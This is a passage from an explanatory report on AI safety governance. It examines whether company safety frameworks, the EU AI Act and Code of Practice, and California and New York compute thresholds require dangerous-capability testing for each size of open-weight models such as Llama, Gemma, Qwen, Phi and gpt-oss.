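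A quick run like this would check, without a full evaluation of the smaller model, whether the larger model is ahead in the domain that matters, which general benchmarks can only suggest. If the smaller model scored far below, the developer could publish both scores and rely on the larger model's results. If the scores were close, the developer would have a reason to fine-tune the smaller model as well.

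Some sizes warrant that extra work more than others. Gemma 4 12B is a strong candidate because it has a new design, accepts audio, beats the 26B-A4B on command-line tasks, and takes up less than 8GB when compressed. Llama 3.2 1B scored 38 points below the 405B on MMLU, so testing it could reasonably wait.

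## What do company frameworks and laws require for each size?

None of the company frameworks or laws discussed here requires a developer to publish a dangerous-capability result for every size of an open model. Most apply only to a company's most capable models, or to those trained with the most computation, so smaller sizes usually fall outside them. The EU's Code of Practice does set conditions for relying on another model's safety results, and they require more than developers' published arguments have provided so far.

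Four of the five developers have a framework for severe risks. OpenAI's current framework is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Meta and Microsoft each published their first framework in February 2025. The table gives the main terms.

| Framework | What triggers a test | Smaller or distilled models | What the company promises to publish |
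|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold | Distilled models count if their capability rises unexpectedly | Scope, results and reasoning for major deployments |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | First outside release of a new frontier model | Optional check for models behind the frontier | Nothing to the public |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Being among the most advanced models | No separate trigger | General information in model cards and papers |
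| Microsoft, February 2025 | Frontier-level scores on general benchmarks | No separate trigger | Evaluations and a risk classification |

### OpenAI: publishing weights can trigger a test

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights. For a weight release, testers should fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b.

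The framework is less clear about gpt-oss-20b. Under a footnote, a model that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. That description fits gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a fine-tuned version of a model OpenAI had tested, but it fits the 20b less well because OpenAI doesn't describe the 20b as a distillation of the 120b. The 20b is therefore in scope only if it had a plausible chance of reaching High itself, and OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it didn't. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides ambiguous cases, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish those decisions.

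OpenAI promises to publish the "scope of testing performed" for major deployments. The gpt-oss card doesn't explain why the biology and hacking tests left out the 20b model, though an explanation would have fit naturally under that promise.

The framework also explains some gaps in the 120b's results. OpenAI classes nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to replicate itself, as "research categories" that it studies but doesn't measure for every covered release. It uses biology tests as indicators for chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

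OpenAI is stricter about marginal risk than Google and Microsoft were in their model reports. It can relax its safeguards if another company releases a High model without comparable safeguards, but it must acknowledge this publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions apply to safeguards and don't determine when a weaker model needs testing.

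OpenAI plans to change the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that early evidence about the company's Astra model called for a broader approach. The changes it describes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, not small or open-weight models.

### Google: Gemma is in scope only if it is near the frontier

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against its "critical capability levels" before the first outside release. To count as frontier, a model must, among other things, have reasoning and agentic abilities that "near or exceed those of other Google models". A Gemma model well behind the current Gemini is therefore outside the requirement, however it compares with other companies' open models.

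For models behind the frontier, Google DeepMind "may" run a quicker check to see whether they need a full assessment. The check can consider a model's origin, size, input types and benchmark scores. This is more careful than relying on size alone, but the check is optional.

A test of one Gemma size does not automatically count for another. Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B would normally count as the same model as the original 31B, but the 12B would not, because Google trained it from scratch with a different design.

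The framework doesn't commit Google to publishing anything about a model that passes. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to inform governments. Google DeepMind recommends strong protection for the weights of models that reach a critical level, but allows the weights to be published if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

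Google published much more than this minimum for its closed flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives findings on weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges from one set and none of 13 from a newer set. It reached the cyber alert threshold, an early warning that Google sets below the critical level.

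That result makes it harder to infer from Gemini's results that Gemma is below the critical level. A weaker model is almost certainly well below that level if the stronger one is, but once the stronger model has set off the alert, a reader needs to know how much less capable the weaker one is.

The Gemini report also contains a good example of explicitly applying one model's test results to another. Google DeepMind ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then checked that the final version was not materially more capable, ran limited extra tests on it and documented these steps. Google could do the same to apply results from one Gemma size to another.

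### Meta and Microsoft: screening for the most advanced models

Meta's framework came too late to apply to any Llama 3 release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of eight AI companies, lists version 1.1, from July 2025. Meta has since issued version 2 as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

Meta released Llama 4 while the first framework was in force. The model card, which Stanford CRFM quotes at length, describes tests in two domains. For CBRN, Meta had experts design evaluations of whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but the quoted passage doesn't give the results. For cyber, Meta tested whether the models could automate attacks and exploit vulnerabilities, and concluded that they "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", but it didn't say whether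 it had tested Scout, Maverick or both.

Microsoft first tests models on general benchmarks in areas such as science, software engineering and tool use. A model that performs at the frontier then gets a deeper assessment of its CBRN, cyber and autonomy capabilities. This screen depends on ability, not parameter count, so it could in principle catch an unusually strong small model.

Phi-3 and the original Phi-4 predate Microsoft's framework. Later Phi models would reach its second stage, a deeper test, only if they matched much larger systems. Their documents report no results in any of the three domains, so Microsoft may have screened them and found nothing that called for the deeper test, or it may not have screened them at all.

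The Future of Life Institute lists no framework for Alibaba, so there is no company threshold against which to compare Qwen.

### Which models are large enough for the law?

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act uses two thresholds, according to the research centre CSET. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations generally counts as general-purpose, and the law presumes that one trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk". Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce severe risks. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

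The second threshold is only a presumption. A company can argue that its model above the threshold lacks the relevant capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below it.

A common approximation for training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

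For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25. The table shows the same calculation for other models, using the developers' figures.

| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
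| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8% |

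Only Llama 3.1 405B is above the legal threshold. The 70B and 8B models in the same family are below it, so the law treats them differently from the 405B model.

For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation uses active parameters. Using all 235 billion of Qwen3's parameters would give 5.1 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

OpenAI hasn't published a token count for gpt-oss, but its hardware figures give an upper limit on training compute. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format widely used for training, so the total at full speed would be about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. Chips usually run well below full speed during training, so gpt-oss-120b is probably under the EU threshold. gpt-oss-20b used just over a tenth of the chip-hours, which puts it further below.

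These estimates may be too low for some legal purposes. The formula covers only the main training run, but the AI Act also counts work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It is less clear whether regulators would count the computation a teacher model uses in distillation to process the text that the student learns from. If they did, Gemma 3 27B's total would pass 10^25 only if its teacher, which Google hasn't named, used at least about 276 billion parameters per token.

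The newest open models are closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold or past it. Qwen3.8 uses about 95 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the threshold after training on 17.5 trillion tokens, less than half the number Alibaba used for Qwen3. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would need 40 trillion tokens, and Gemma 4 31B would need 54 trillion.

### Compute doesn't track ability across generations

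Meta trained Maverick with about a seventeenth of the compute it used for Llama 3.1 405B, but Maverick scored well above the older model in science and programming, according to Meta's own results as quoted by Stanford CRFM. Scout also scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 57.2 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.7 | 32.8 | 43.4 |

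The EU's compute threshold therefore covers the older, weaker model but neither of the newer ones, partly because the newer models' totals exclude the compute used to train their much larger teacher model, Behemoth. A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to danger as training methods improve, and small models that learn from large ones are the most likely to fall below it.

### California and New York set the line ten times higher

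California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of that amount, and Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. No other model in the compute table reaches a tenth of the threshold.

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new or substantially modified model above the threshold. Models already released in 2025 don't need a summary unless the developer releases a substantially modified version.

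OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all exceed the revenue figure, but they have to report only on their large models. A company could therefore have to report in detail on its closed flagship model but not at all on a small open model it releases the same day.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian law and the EU Code, and it follows these legal definitions. It says that the older Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on compute thresholds. The voluntary Preparedness Framework therefore requires more of gpt-oss than the policy OpenAI wrote for regulators.

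New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 could have reached small models, because it also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Lawmakers later revised the act to follow California's more closely. Even as first passed, the provision would have applied to Gemma 3 only if its teacher model was above the threshold, which outsiders can't establish.

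The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they had already placed on the market. The later deadline covers Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but not the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released three days after the rules began to apply.

### What "similarly safe or safer" means in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Under the code, a developer may not need to repeat the full assessment for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, which is the idea behind most of the extensions discussed so far. But the developer has to establish that the model is no more dangerous for each risk separately, in two stages.

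It first needs a "safe reference model" that meets three conditions:

1. The reference model has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out on July 10, 2025 can qualify without this.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
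3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference:

1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
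3. No known difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

Where information or measurements are uncertain, the developer must leave a safety margin.

These conditions do not include model size. A lower parameter count may suggest lower scores, but the developer still has to run the benchmarks on both models. Doing so is similar to the quick comparison that would have strengthened the case for the untested sizes of Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss.

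If a model passes the comparison, its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the model report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that the developer can also skip independent outside evaluation. OpenAI's governance framework cites the same provision as a reason not to update a report at its six-monthly review. Because of the publishing exemption, a developer may do the comparison properly and still leave the public with no more evidence than if it had done nothing.

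The Code also makes it hard to rely on a competitor's model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers typically have the necessary information only about their own models. Google, for Gemma, and Microsoft, for Phi, made the general claim that stronger open models already exist. That claim would fail at the first stage because neither company named a reference model.

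### Trying the conditions on gpt-oss-20b

Both gpt-oss models are probably below the compute threshold, so OpenAI may never have had to apply the provision to them. They are still useful examples because OpenAI has published many scores for each.

OpenAI knows gpt-oss-120b well, and its tests, including those after adversarial fine-tuning, placed the model below High. But because OpenAI released it after July 10, 2025, the model could serve as the reference only if it also had a full assessment under the Code and a report to the AI Office, in addition to a model card.

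The first comparison, of how the models could cause harm, is debatable. An attacker would use either model in much the same way, but the 20b runs on a computer with 16GB of memory. If the main concern is a novice working at home, OpenAI would have to explain why wider access doesn't create a materially different scenario.

The 20b would probably pass this step on general benchmarks. It leads the 120b in only two comparisons, by less than a point each, and OpenAI could probably disregard both. However, the benchmarks have to be relevant to the risk. OpenAI has published no biological-weapons or hacking scores for the 20b, so outsiders can't complete the step for the domains that matter most.

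The last comparison raises fewer difficulties because the two models share a design. The 20b refuses some kinds of harmful requests less reliably, but this matters little because anyone can remove the refusals from either model.

The 20b would probably pass if its missing scores were as low as its general results suggest. Gemma 4 12B would have more trouble passing if Google chose the 26B-A4B as the reference model instead of the 31B, because the 12B outscores the 26B-A4B on two multi-step agentic tests.

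### Who has signed the Code?

The European Commission lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, according to an extract on ai-for-less-suffering.pages.dev. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Alibaba was not on the list the Commission published that August.

The AI Act applies whether or not a company signs the code of practice. Meta, which didn't sign, must still meet the Act's requirements for Llama 3.1 405B but has to show compliance in some other way. The three signatories have to follow the code's safety chapter only for models with systemic risk, which probably excludes Gemma 3, Phi-4 and gpt-oss.

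### Outside scorers rate one model per company

The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index (December 2025) gives developers a point for each kind of information they disclose. For Llama 4, Meta earned points for listing the risks it considered and publishing risk thresholds, but not for reporting risk results, because it gave no precise measurements, or for disclosing outside evaluators. Alibaba earned none of these four points for Qwen3.

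A developer could earn a point for risk results without testing dangerous capabilities. In Stanford CRFM's example of a sufficient answer, an imaginary company reports the results of a refusal test, listing how often attacks got its model to produce harmful answers about bioweapons, hacking and other subjects.

None of the risk indicators requires results by size. Each refers to "the model", even when a release contains several. Under data size, for instance, Meta disclosed separate figures for Scout and Maverick, but the raters recorded only Maverick's.

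The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lacks separate ratings for each open model size. It compared how hard companies tried to draw out their models' abilities, using GPT-5 for OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google and Qwen3-Max for Alibaba. All three are closed models, so good marks for them would not show whether the companies tried as hard with gpt-oss, Gemma or the downloadable Qwen sizes. Meta's entry is "Llama 4", with no size given.
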